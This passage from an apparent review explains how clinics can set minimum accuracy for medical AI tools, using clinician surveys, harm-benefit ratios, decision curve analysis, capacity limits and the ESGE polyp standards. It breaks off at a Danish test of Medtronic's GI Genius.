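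A small American study is the exception to the pattern of high demands. Liaw, Ramos Silva and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of How Clinicians and Staff Members Use a Diabetes AI Prediction Tool*, interviewed 22 clinicians and staff in 2021 and early 2022 about a tool to predict whose diabetes would be poorly controlled in the following year. Participants read that a human team had predicted correctly for 800 of 1,000 patients, then said how many the AI would have to get right before they would consider using it. The answers ranged from 20 to 900 and averaged 617, and only 6 of the 22 participants wanted more than 800.

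Clinicians have good reasons to accept lower accuracy from this tool. A wrong prediction might lead to an extra appointment or a missed chance to offer one, which is far less serious than a missed heart attack. Several participants also said that they had nothing like it at present. But their answers may reflect the way accuracy was measured just as much. By the study's own figures, nearly a third of patients with diabetes have poor control, so a program that predicted good control for everyone would be right about roughly 670 patients in 1,000. It would exceed the average requirement without identifying any patient who needed help. Whoever answered 20 probably understood the question differently, since a tool that met only that requirement would almost always be wrong.

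### The miss rate doctors accept for heart attack

Emergency physicians have long argued about how often they can safely send home a patient who then has a heart attack. The usual reference is *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013), a survey of emergency physicians from several countries. They stated what risk they would accept of a discharged patient having a major adverse cardiac event, such as a heart attack or cardiac arrest, within 30 days. The acceptable risk was 1% or less, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Serial High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Measurements in the Emergency Setting* (Kavsak, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021). Researchers have since used this figure to require that tests for ruling out heart attack reach 99% sensitivity.

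The Canadian data in the same paper show that a 1% miss rate and 99% sensitivity are different requirements. Kavsak and colleagues tested three published rules based on repeated blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Among 935 patients with suspected ACS, the most sensitive rule cleared 336, of whom 2 had a heart attack or died within 30 days. That is 0.6% of the cleared patients, which is within the 1% limit. But 146 patients in the whole group had such an event, so the rule's sensitivity was 98.6%, below the 99% standard. No rule reached 99% in this group or in a larger one of 2,966 patients.

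Estimates of current care also depend on which patients are counted. Doctors often quote a 2% miss rate for heart attacks in emergency departments. First10EM's *Stress Tests Part 1* traces this figure to a study in which doctors sent home 19 people with heart attacks. They were about 2% of the patients who had heart attacks, but only 0.2% of the 10,689 patients in the study. A physician who asks for a miss rate "under 1%" may therefore be asking for a large improvement, if the rate is a share of heart attacks, or for less than emergency departments already achieve, if it is a share of all patients.

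Later surveys found that many doctors would accept only a risk below 1%. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, repeated the question with 509 clinicians at a 2018 emergency medicine conference. Nearly half would accept a risk of only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and 29% would accept 1–2%. Soon after the survey, the American College of Emergency Physicians published a guideline that called 1–2% acceptable. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked 126 respondents at the 2021 conference and got nearly the same answers. They suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps the figure low, and that the word "missed" in the question suggests bad practice to doctors.

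Other groups have accepted higher error rates. Experienced emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals put the limit between 1% and 5%, and a narrow majority chose 1–2%, according to MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*.

In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, about 70% of 313 Dutch GPs would accept a miss rate between 0.1% and 1% for acute coronary syndrome (ACS) in patients without typical symptoms. Three-quarters wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each ACS case. The researchers conclude that GPs can't meet both limits by judgment alone. To keep the miss rate below 1%, they would have to refer nearly everyone, and if they limited unnecessary referrals to 25–50 per case, they would miss 1–5%.

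How strict the referral limit is depends on how common ACS is among the patients. At the out-of-hours clinic, sending all 1,000 patients to hospital would produce 950 unnecessary referrals for 50 cases, or 19 per case, which is well within a limit of 50. If only 1% of patients without typical symptoms had ACS, sending all of them would produce 99 unnecessary referrals per case, so GPs would have to refer more selectively to stay within the limit. A clinic that copied "at most 50 per case" into its requirement without checking how common ACS is among its own patients could set a limit that has no effect.

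### What clinicians ask for besides accuracy

*What Clinicians Want AI to Measure, and How They Want It Done* reports interviews with 28 clinicians in 14 countries about tools for assessing patients. The clinicians cared more about reliable performance and a good fit with their daily work than about understanding the algorithm. They wanted tools that need little data entry and still work when a patient's record is incomplete. A clinic can test for the second by including incomplete records among its edge cases. They also wanted evidence that patients do better when clinicians use the tool, which a minimum sensitivity or specificity can't provide.

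These clinicians also said that they assess a patient by combining the severity of the present illness with the person's health before it began, while many existing tools handle the two separately. Two 80-year-olds might arrive with the same pulse, temperature and blood pressure, though one was gardening last week and the other hasn't left bed for a year. A tool that scores only the present illness could meet the minimum accuracy on average and still be a poor guide to either patient.

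Half of the 22 participants in the diabetes study wanted to know how the developers had built the tool and why it considered a particular patient high-risk, so that they could judge its credibility. This may be because the tool did not exist yet and had no track record. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. In one of them, 20 doctors and nurses at an American hospital that already used AI to detect sepsis were generally willing to trust the system without fully understanding it.

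### How much weight the answers can bear

Clinicians can demand perfection in a questionnaire without facing the consequences, but a clinic that adopts the same standard has to find beds and staff for the extra referrals or go without the tool. Extra admissions can also harm patients. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that a preventable adverse event contributed to the death of 1 in 164 patients admitted to hospital. The risk is surely lower for someone with mild chest pain, who is much less sick than the average inpatient. But a doctor who would admit that patient to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of a cardiac event may be exposing them to a greater danger.

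Physicians do not apply such strict standards to everything they already use. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports that the Swedish physicians had only moderate trust in AI. They trusted chat-based tools about as much as the AI systems now often used to read ECGs, but while just over 70% had tried chat-based tools, few used them in clinical decisions.

The human figures in the Swedish questionnaire probably influenced the answers as well. People who have just read a number tend to stay near it when they give their own, an effect called anchoring. Few physicians would volunteer 50% as an acceptable specificity, but it looks like an improvement on the nurse's 34%. If the nurse had referred only 20 of the 100 patients unnecessarily, respondents would be unlikely to have accepted 50 from the AI. Anchoring doesn't explain everything, since most participants in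 the diabetes study asked for less than the 800 they were shown.

Leaving out the figure for human performance would not solve this, because respondents would then guess at current performance and overestimate it. Most of the Dutch GPs estimated that they and their colleagues missed between 0.5% and 5% of ACS cases, while one Dutch study that included out-of-hours clinics found that 8.2% were missed. A better check is to split the sample randomly in half, give each half a different figure for human performance, and compare their answers.

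The Swedish survey has the strongest sample of the surveys on AI because it started from a random sample of physicians, although more than half did not respond. The others relied mostly on volunteers. In the 2019 survey, the response rate was 20% among ophthalmologists, 13% among dermatologists and 5% among radiologists and radiation oncologists. The pancreatic cancer survey was emailed to 7,929 radiologists and technologists, of whom at most 173 clicked on the link, and the team found more respondents through social media. People with strong views about AI are more likely to answer such invitations, but they could be enthusiasts or sceptics, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased.

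A more serious weakness is that respondents in most of these surveys never had to choose between the two errors. The answers don't show whether a physician who answered "95 and 50" in the Swedish survey would exchange that for 98 and 45. The radiologists' rankings suggest that having to choose changes people's minds.

A clinic can easily ask its own staff a better question, such as whether they would prefer a tool that, among its 1,000 patients, misses 1 ACS patient and sends 380 people to hospital unnecessarily, or one that misses 3 and sends 190. A GP who prefers the first is willing to send at least 95 people to hospital unnecessarily to catch one more case. The clinic can vary the numbers until the GP can't decide, which shows how many unnecessary hospital visits that GP would accept to catch one more case. It can then use that number to calculate the minimum performance a tool must have.

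### Whether AI should have to beat humans

The Swedish respondents clearly wanted AI to perform better than humans, and there are good arguments for this. A tool that matches human performance in a vendor's test will often do worse on a new clinic's patients, so a margin above the human level protects against that drop. A tool that overlooks heart attacks in women with diabetes will also repeat the error at every clinic that installs it, whereas a nurse who makes the same mistake affects one clinic, and a colleague may notice. Clinicians also worry about who will answer for a machine's mistakes, and specialists in the 2019 survey ranked this liability among their three greatest concerns.

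Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) take the opposite view in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*. They argue that cost-effectiveness and speed are reasons to require less predictive accuracy from AI than from people. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* similarly argues that even a modestly accurate tool can ease workload, save resources and give more people access to care, though the paper goes on to present respondents who disagreed.

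Under the access argument, a tool that is less accurate than specialists can still find more cases if it examines more people. As an invented example, suppose 100 people in a district of 1,000 have an eye disease, and the specialists, who detect 90% of cases, can examine only 600 residents a year. They will find about 54 cases. A tool that detects only 80% but can examine all 1,000 residents will find 80. A rule that AI must beat the specialists would block that tool and leave 26 more people undiagnosed. The comparison holds only if the tool's false alarms do not fill the specialists' appointments, so the district would still need a minimum for specificity.

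Even a clinician who sees every patient can benefit from a less accurate tool if the two make different mistakes. If a radiologist finds 85 of 100 cancers and a tool finds 80, including 8 of the 15 the radiologist missed, together they find 93, provided the radiologist acts on those 8 flags. Chu and colleagues likewise think a pancreatic cancer tool that falls below their respondents' minimums could probably still improve radiologists' reports. The demand that a decision aid be better than the best specialist would exclude such a tool. That is the wrong test for this use because what matters is how well the radiologist performs with the tool.

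The case for a lower standard is therefore strongest where patients would otherwise wait a long time or see nobody, and much weaker where a tool would replace a competent clinician who is available. The out-of-hours clinic falls in between. Its GPs see every patient with or without the tool, so a tool that only agreed with them would cost money without changing anything. The same tool might be worth having at the telephone desk, where callers wait for a GP to become free.

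If a clinic accepts a less accurate tool to improve speed or access, it should also set a minimum for that improvement. For example, it could require that callers with chest pain get a decision at least 20 minutes sooner, with no more missed cases than now. Otherwise, it could give up accuracy without getting the improvement.

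## Working out a minimum from harms, benefits and clinic capacity

The hardest number to get when calculating a minimum performance is how many people a GP would send to hospital unnecessarily to catch one more case of acute coronary syndrome (ACS). A GP might accept up to 95, for example. The clinic also has to know how common ACS is among its patients, how well its GPs identify it now, and how many people the hospital can see. It can then calculate which combinations of sensitivity and specificity would make patients better off, instead of copying a percentage from a survey.

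### The harm-benefit ratio

The harm-benefit ratio is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one case correctly found. The harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is when the tool flags them than when it doesn't. The benefit is how much better off a sick patient is when the tool flags them than when it misses them. A clinic doesn't have to estimate the two separately, because the calculation uses only their ratio. If its staff would accept at most 20 false alarms to find one more case, the ratio is 1/20, or 0.05.

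The minimum follows in a few lines, which Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, sets out for researchers who develop new tests. For the average patient assessed:

Total benefit = prevalence × sensitivity × benefit of a case found

Total harm = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × harm of a false alarm

Acting on the tool's flags does more good than acting on no one if the total benefit is larger than the total harm. Rearranging gives:

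sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) > [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × (harm of a false alarm ÷ benefit of a case found)

The left side is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a sick person than a healthy one. The right side is the number of healthy people for every sick one, multiplied by the harm-benefit ratio. A tool therefore has to be better when the disease is rarer or when a false alarm does more damage. Kerr's three cancer examples differ enormously:

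| What a positive test leads to | Prevalence | False alarms accepted per case found | Minimum for sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy after surgery for early colon cancer | 10% | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Extra mammograms between routine screenings | 0.15% | 250 | 2.7 |
| Surgery to look for ovarian cancer | 0.025% | 9 | 444 |

The 2.3 in the first row comes from what doctors already do. They routinely give chemotherapy to patients with stage 3 colon cancer, 30% of whom would otherwise relapse, so a 30% risk is evidently enough to justify it. That means treating about 70 people who would not have relapsed for every 30 who would, or about 2.3 for each one.

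A test for the extra mammograms would be useful even if it found only 13% of the cancers and raised false alarms in 5% of women. A test for ovarian cancer that found 80% of cases would need a specificity of about 99.8%. A specificity of 92.5% would be enough if women with a positive result then had an ultrasound scan, and only those with a positive scan had surgery. This assumes that the errors of the test and the scan are independent, which Kerr calls a "big assumption". Still, a clinic that can't find a good enough tool may be able to meet its requirement by adding a second check.

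Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues (2016) present the same method in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* and warn that it assumes harms and benefits are similar for everyone tested. They also want any test that passes to be evaluated in a study of patient outcomes.

At the chest-pain clinic, there are 19 patients without ACS for each one who has it. With 95 false alarms accepted per case, the minimum is 19 ÷ 95, or 0.2. A tool that flagged everybody would score 1 and pass. The test is too easy because it compares the tool only with sending nobody to hospital, which no clinic would do. The GPs also have to compare the tool with sending everybody and with their own judgment.

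### The risk at which a clinician would act

A GP who accepts 95 needless referrals per case is willing to refer anyone whose risk of ACS is above 1 in 96, or about 1%. Any harm-benefit ratio converts into such a threshold:

threshold ÷ (1 − threshold) = harm of a false alarm ÷ benefit of a case found

The idea goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. They should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the higher one. A test is worth doing only in between, where its result could change the decision. The National Academies illustrate this with an exercise test that leaves a patient with a 98% chance of disease if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. Most doctors would treat the patient as ill either way, so the result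 would rarely change their decision. Similarly, an AI tool that mostly flags patients whom GPs would refer anyway changes few referrals.

In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that this approach treats a test as having one fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests produce a score, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the patient was to be ill before the test. Doctors who ignore this will test too few people. The objection applies to most AI tools, so a clinic should repeat the calculation at several cut-offs before rejecting a tool.

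Clinicians can also find their threshold without comparing two tools. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes raising a hypothetical patient's risk from 1% and lowering it from 99% until the doctor is no longer sure whether to act.

Clinicians can sometimes calculate the threshold from trial results instead. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. For someone with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so 10% is the threshold. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A better treatment therefore justifies more false alarms, and a clinic should recalculate its minimum when treatment improves.

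Once the clinic has a threshold, it can check a tool against measures that doctors already know. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves two rules:

- Acting on the tool's flags is better than acting on no one exactly when the PPV is above the threshold.
- Acting on the flags is better than acting on everyone exactly when the share of unflagged patients who have the disease is below the threshold.

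A tool that exactly met the chest-pain clinic's requirement of 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity would pass both checks at a threshold of 1%, because its PPV would be 11% and 0.2% of the patients it did not flag would have ACS.

The rules also show how a badly calibrated tool does harm. If it overestimates risk, healthy people are flagged, which lowers the PPV. If it underestimates risk, sick people stay in the unflagged group. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk, which made using it worse than doing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk.

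### A tool compared with a nurse

Suppose 1,000 people call a telephone line and 100 of them have a true emergency. The nurse's figures are those given to respondents in the Swedish survey, and the other figures are invented.

| | Nurse | Tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 95% | |
| Specificity | 34% | 25% | |
| Emergencies found | 84 | 95 | 11 more |
| People sent needlessly | 594 | 675 | 81 more |

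Compared with the nurse, the tool finds 11 more emergencies and makes 81 more needless referrals, or about 7.4 for each extra emergency. It is worth using in place of the nurse only if finding one more emergency outweighs about 7.4 needless referrals.

Net benefit puts both kinds of result into a single number. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced it as a way to judge prediction models by their consequences:

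Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × harm-benefit ratio

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to a trader's profit. Cases found are the income, false alarms are the costs, and the harm-benefit ratio is the exchange rate between them. If the service judges that 10 needless referrals do as much harm as finding one emergency does good, the tool's 675 false alarms per 1,000 callers cancel out 67.5 of the 95 emergencies it finds. Its net benefit is 27.5 per 1,000 callers, equivalent to finding 27.5 emergencies with no false alarms.

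| Needless referrals equal to one emergency found | Refer no one | Nurse | Tool | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −34.8 | −40.0 | −80.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 55.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

The tool is the best of the four options if the service would accept between about 7.4 and 45 needless referrals per emergency. If the service would accept more than 45, it should refer every caller and save the cost of the tool. If it would accept fewer than about 7, even the nurse does more harm than good. That suggests the figure is too low, because no emergency line would stop referring people.

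A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Clinicians should agree on a reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the curve. Vickers and colleagues say that people often look at the curve first, then choose the thresholds at which the model looks good. In their prostate example, the range stops at 20% because they think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy.

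The service can now calculate its floor. At 10 needless referrals per emergency, a tool has to score more than the nurse's 24.6:

| Sensitivity of the tool | Specificity it must exceed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 38.4% |
| 84% | 34.0% |
| 90% | 27.3% |
| 95% | 21.8% |
| 98% | 18.4% |

The service may still find the first row unacceptable. A tool with 80% sensitivity would miss 4 more emergencies than the nurse, offset by fewer needless referrals. A service unwilling to miss more emergencies than it does now can add a separate minimum of 84% for sensitivity.

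The table also leaves out the effort of running the tool. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting an amount for this effort from the tool's net benefit, although in theory any gain is worth having. To set the amount, staff ask how many callers they would put through a perfect tool to find one more emergency. If the answer is 200, they subtract 1/200, or 5 per 1,000 callers. The tool's lead over the nurse is only 2.9 per 1,000 at an exchange rate of 10, which is too small to justify the effort, but at an exchange rate of 20 the lead is about 7, which is large enough.

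### When the clinic cannot see everyone the tool flags

These calculations assume that someone can see every flagged patient. Suppose a tool flags 250 people, 50 of whom are sick, and a clinic has 100 appointments, which it fills in no particular order. It sees 40% of the flagged people and therefore reaches about 20 of the 50. When there are more flags than appointments:

Sick patients reached = appointments × PPV

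A less sensitive tool can then be the better choice. Suppose a second tool flags only 120 of the same people, and 40 of them are sick.

| Appointments available | Sick patients reached with the first tool | Sick patients reached with the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 33 |
| 200 | 40 | 40 |
| 250 | 50 | 40 |

The first tool is better only if the clinic has more than 200 appointments. A clinic with few appointments should therefore set a minimum for PPV as well as for sensitivity and specificity.

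It can also stop filling appointments at random. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a simulation of three ways to share out scarce places. Giving places to the patients who would benefit most produced 45–60% more total benefit than giving them out at random, and 18–25% more than giving them to anyone above a fixed risk until none were left. The advantage grew as places became scarcer. A real clinic has to estimate how much each patient would benefit, so its gain would probably be smaller.

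In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit that remains when capacity is limited "realized net benefit". They show how much net benefit a hospital loses when a tool recommends patients for intensive care and only three beds are free. The hospital can recover some of the loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but a false alarm then does more harm because it takes up a bed that a surgical patient could have used.

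### The Stanford profile for an inherited heart disease

The fullest published example for an AI tool comes from Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California. *Designing Clinically Useful AI* (Parsa, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) presents a target product profile for tools that detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a thickening of the heart muscle that often runs in families and can be fatal. A target product profile lists a product's minimum and preferred characteristics before anyone builds or buys it. Drug developers use such profiles, and the World Health Organization publishes them for diagnostic tests.

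Doctors miss many people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), and several AI tools can detect it from an ECG with an AUC above 0.95. But confirming the diagnosis takes heart imaging and specialists, and many hospitals are short of both. Parsa and colleagues therefore asked how good a tool would have to be for Stanford's existing clinics to handle the patients it flagged.

They first drew the workflow. Currently, a primary care doctor refers a patient to an HCM triage service, which passes likely cases to a specialist clinic. In the new workflow, an AI tool screens ECGs and flags patients for triage. Both services have a fixed number of appointments a week, and patients who don't get one remain undiagnosed.

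Next, they attached a yearly risk of death from HCM to each outcome.

| Outcome | Yearly risk of death from HCM |
|---|---|
| Has HCM and receives treatment | 0.5% |
| Has HCM and remains undiagnosed | up to 5% |
| Does not have HCM | 0% |

They assumed that the specialists would never diagnose HCM in someone who doesn't have it. The only harm from a false positive in the model is therefore that it uses up an appointment.

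Finally, they simulated the workflow with many combinations of sensitivity (from about 50% to 97.5%) and specificity (from about 80% to 99%), and compared deaths from HCM with those under the present referral system. At Stanford's existing capacity, only tools with a specificity of about 92.5% or higher reduced deaths. Less specific tools filled the triage appointments with healthy people, and in part of the range more people died than under the present system. With 50% more capacity in both services, a specificity of 85% was enough, which allows up to 150 false flags per 1,000 people without HCM instead of 75.

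Parsa and colleagues then modelled two tools at every possible cut-off. The tool with an AUC of 0.95 reduced deaths at most cut-offs, but the one with an AUC of 0.85 did not reduce them at any. Stanford could reject the second tool without a trial, unless it added appointments or raised the specificity of the whole process with a second check, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.

The deaths are simulated, so the results depend on the assumptions. At the 0.925 boundary, the tool and the present system lead to the same number of deaths. If every diagnosed patient gains the same amount, halving the 5% figure does not move that boundary. But patients whom doctors refer may be sicker, and gain more from treatment, than those a tool finds on a routine ECG. The tool would then have to find more patients to break even. The model also leaves out the worry and cost of a false flag, and counting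 them would raise the required specificity.

Results from a real tool show that the specificity is achievable. Cleveland Clinic's *AI enhanced ECG analysis shows strong accuracy in detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* reports that an algorithm flagged 1,265 of 45,873 patients at its most inclusive cut-off. Of these, 511 already had an HCM diagnosis, 63 received a new one and 691 did not have the disease. That is 11 false alarms for each new diagnosis, and a specificity of roughly 98.5%. The reported sensitivity of 100% is much less informative because it follows from the study's design. The tool would probably not overwhelm Stanford's clinics, but these figures can't show whether it would save lives there.

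### Who decides how bad a false alarm is

*Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the harm-benefit ratio "typically subjective", and clinicians disagree about it. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancer and helps surgeons choose between a major and a more conservative operation. Guidance often recommends acting at a risk of 10%, but when the team consulted clinicians from several countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who acts at 5% accepts 19 unnecessary major operations for each cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

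A vendor may already have set the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms without consulting anyone. Developers sometimes choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this makes the threshold equal to the prevalence. At the chest-pain clinic, where 5% of patients have ACS, finding one case would be treated as worth 19 false alarms simply because of that prevalence.

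Patients often accept far more false alarms than professionals do. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two versions of a CT scan for bowel cancer, one of which found more cancers but sent more healthy people for a colonoscopy.

| Extra false alarms accepted for each extra finding (median) | Patients | Professionals |
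|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Polyp | 22 | 6 |

The patients might have accepted even more than 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies to find one cancer, because that was the highest number the researchers offered. The number is hard to take literally, because the participants had been told that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 person in 500, and that many colonoscopies would injure eight or nine people for each cancer found. When the researchers spelled out the harms to those who had refused to set any limit, about a third changed their minds.

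Many people may not weigh the two errors against each other at all. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026), 1,018 people in the UK chose between screening programmes. About two-thirds favoured screening so strongly that they would probably accept it even if it brought only harm. Only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. A clinic that asked its patients for a harm-benefit ratio would therefore get no usable number from most of them. People may be less attached to emergency department visits than to cancer screening, but a clinic would need to ask its patients to find out.

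Patients know better than clinicians how much a false alarm disrupts their lives, so a clinic should ask them about that. It shouldn't expect them to judge the harm to other people, because someone who happily accepts an unnecessary appointment may not realise that a sicker patient needed it. The clinic can work out that harm from its own appointment figures.

Staff and patients don't have to agree on a single threshold. Vickers and colleagues would adopt a tool if it has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, and they consider its value unproven if another option is better at some of them. In the telephone example, one nurse might accept 10 needless referrals per emergency and another 40, and the tool would be the best option for both.

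### Varying the inputs and reporting a range

The other inputs are uncertain too. The telephone service may not know how many of its callers have a true emergency, and the tool's sensitivity may be lower than in the vendor's test. The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation with low, middle and high values. The next table keeps the nurse's figures and the tool's specificity of 25% fixed. It shows how many needless referrals per emergency the service must be willing to accept for the tool to be the best of the four options.

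| Callers with a true emergency | Tool's sensitivity 92% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–59 | 16–95 | 15–238 |
| 10% | 10–28 | 7–45 | 7–113 |
| 20% | 5–13 | 3–20 | 3–50 |

Suppose the staff would accept 18. With a sensitivity of 95% or more, the tool is the best option in every row, so the service could require 95% without knowing how common emergencies are. With 92%, the tool is the best option only in the middle row. If the service counted the emergencies in a few months of past calls and found that they made up about 10%, it could safely lower its minimum to 92%. Counting past calls usually takes much less work than finding a better tool.

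The service should report the whole table, or at least the best and worst cases, along with the values it assumed, because the figure of 7.4 holds only if 10% of callers have an emergency and the tool's sensitivity is 95%. Free software can test many more combinations. For example, *predictNMB* simulates a hypothetical model over a range of inputs and reports the results in money. It is meant for people who want to know how good a model must be to be useful. Parsa and colleagues have also published the code for the Stanford simulation.

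Specialists disagree about how to handle chance variation in the test results. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit. Someone in a hurry, they say, should take the bus that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the margin of error around net benefit. The bus argument works well for a clinic choosing between two similar tools, since it has to pick one anyway. It is weaker when a tool would replace a nurse, because the service can't easily rehire and retrain staff if the tool's better result was due to chance. In that case, the lower end of the tool's margin of error should still be above the nurse's score.

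## Minimums set by medical societies and the WHO, and tools tested against them

For a few tasks, a clinic doesn't have to work out its own minimum because a medical society or the World Health Organization (WHO) has published one. Researchers have tested AI tools against these minimums, including tools that judge small polyps during a colonoscopy and tools that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Tools of both kinds have fallen short. Experts have advised against letting the polyp tools decide what to remove, but the tuberculosis software may still be worth using.

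### Two shortcuts for small polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the large bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can slowly turn into cancer. Many others, such as most hyperplastic polyps, are harmless. Doctors usually remove every polyp and send it to a pathologist, who identifies the type under a microscope. Up to 60% of polyps are 5 mm across or smaller, and only about 1 in 3,000 of these contains cancer, according to Houwen, Hassan and colleagues, in *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*. Most of the work of removing and examining small polyps therefore prevents very little cancer.

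A doctor or an AI tool that could identify the type from the camera image would allow two shortcuts:

- **Leave in place.** The doctor does not remove a small polyp that looks harmless, provided it is in the rectum or the sigmoid colon, the last parts of the bowel. Polyps there are called rectosigmoid. A mistake leaves an adenoma in the patient.
- **Resect and discard.** The doctor removes the polyp but throws it away instead of sending it to a pathologist. A mistake can't leave an adenoma behind, but it can give the patient the wrong date for the next colonoscopy, because that date depends partly on which types of polyp the doctor found.

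Each shortcut needs its own floor because the mistakes do different harm. Societies in Europe and the United States have both set them.

| | Leave in place | Resect and discard |
|---|---|---|
| European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy | At least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity | At least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity |
| American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy | An NPV of at least 90% | At least 90% agreement with pathologists on when the next colonoscopy is due |

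All four minimums apply only to polyps that the doctor or tool classifies with high confidence. Doctors still remove the rest and send them to a pathologist.

### How the societies chose the numbers

The American society set its thresholds in 2011, before it knew which technologies would meet them. It says that a technology that meets the thresholds is fit for use by properly trained doctors. The European society considered the American criteria impractical to measure in daily work and published its own in December 2021.

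A panel of specialists chose the European figures by voting in up to three rounds, and a proposal needed 80% agreement to pass. Before voting, the panel saw simulated results showing what each candidate minimum would mean for patients. The simulation used records from two real groups of patients and had a virtual endoscopist, which could represent a doctor or an AI system, assess their polyps at 756 combinations of skill. These are some of the results for people having a colonoscopy as their first screening test.

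| Adenomas recognised | Hyperplastic polyps recognised | Potentially dangerous polyps left in place, per 1,000 patients | Unnecessary removals avoided, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 44 | 324 |
| 90% | 60% | 26 | 243 |
| 90% | 80% | 26 | 324 |
| 90% | 100% | 26 | 404 |
| 100% | 80% | 8 | 324 |

The third row corresponds to the minimum the panel chose, which 21 of the 22 members agreed to. At that minimum, patients would avoid about 12 polyp removals for every potentially dangerous polyp left in place. Among people who had a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test, more of the polyps are adenomas, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

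This minimum is far looser than the 99% sensitivity that emergency physicians want for heart attacks, but a missed small polyp is far less dangerous. If 1 in 3,000 contains cancer, 26 polyps per 1,000 patients means roughly one cancer left behind per 100,000 patients. Houwen and colleagues also cite a Japanese study in which none of 508 small adenomas left untreated became an advanced growth in five years.

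The simulation gives less support to the floor for resect and discard. Under the European follow-up rules, the date of the next colonoscopy would be right for 95% of patients if 80% of adenomas and 80% of hyperplastic polyps were recognised. It would also be right for 95% if only 60% of each type were recognised, and for 96% if all were, so these results can't explain why the panel chose 80% instead of 60%. Accuracy matters much more under the American rules. The date would be right for 66% of patients if 60% of each type were recognised, for 80% if 80% were, and for 96% if all were. A tool that just met the European floor could therefore fail the American requirement of 90% agreement.

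The European society set both minimums for AI systems as well as for doctors. It referred to them a year later in a statement on AI, *Expected value of artificial intelligence in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Messmann, Bisschops and colleagues, 2022). The statement's task force agreed unanimously that doctors using AI should meet the existing standards for small polyps before anyone takes either shortcut. For most other tasks, it set no percentage and asked only that doctors using AI perform comparably to experienced endoscopists. Several members declared fees or research funding from companies that sell such tools, including Medtronic, but these ties don't seem to have made the minimum easy to meet, judging by a test of Medtronic's own tool.

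### The Danish test of June 2026

*Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) tested Medtronic's GI Genius at four Danish centres. The tool analyses the camera image and labels each polyp "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction". Doctors removed the polyps as usual, and the researchers compared the tool's labels with the pathologists' findings. The tool gave a usable label to 184 small rectosigmoid polyps.

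| | Adenoma, according to the pathologist | Not an adenoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool's label: adenoma** | 107 | 46 | 153 |
| **Tool's label: non-adenoma** | 8 | 23 | 31 |
| **Total** | 115 | 69 | 184 |

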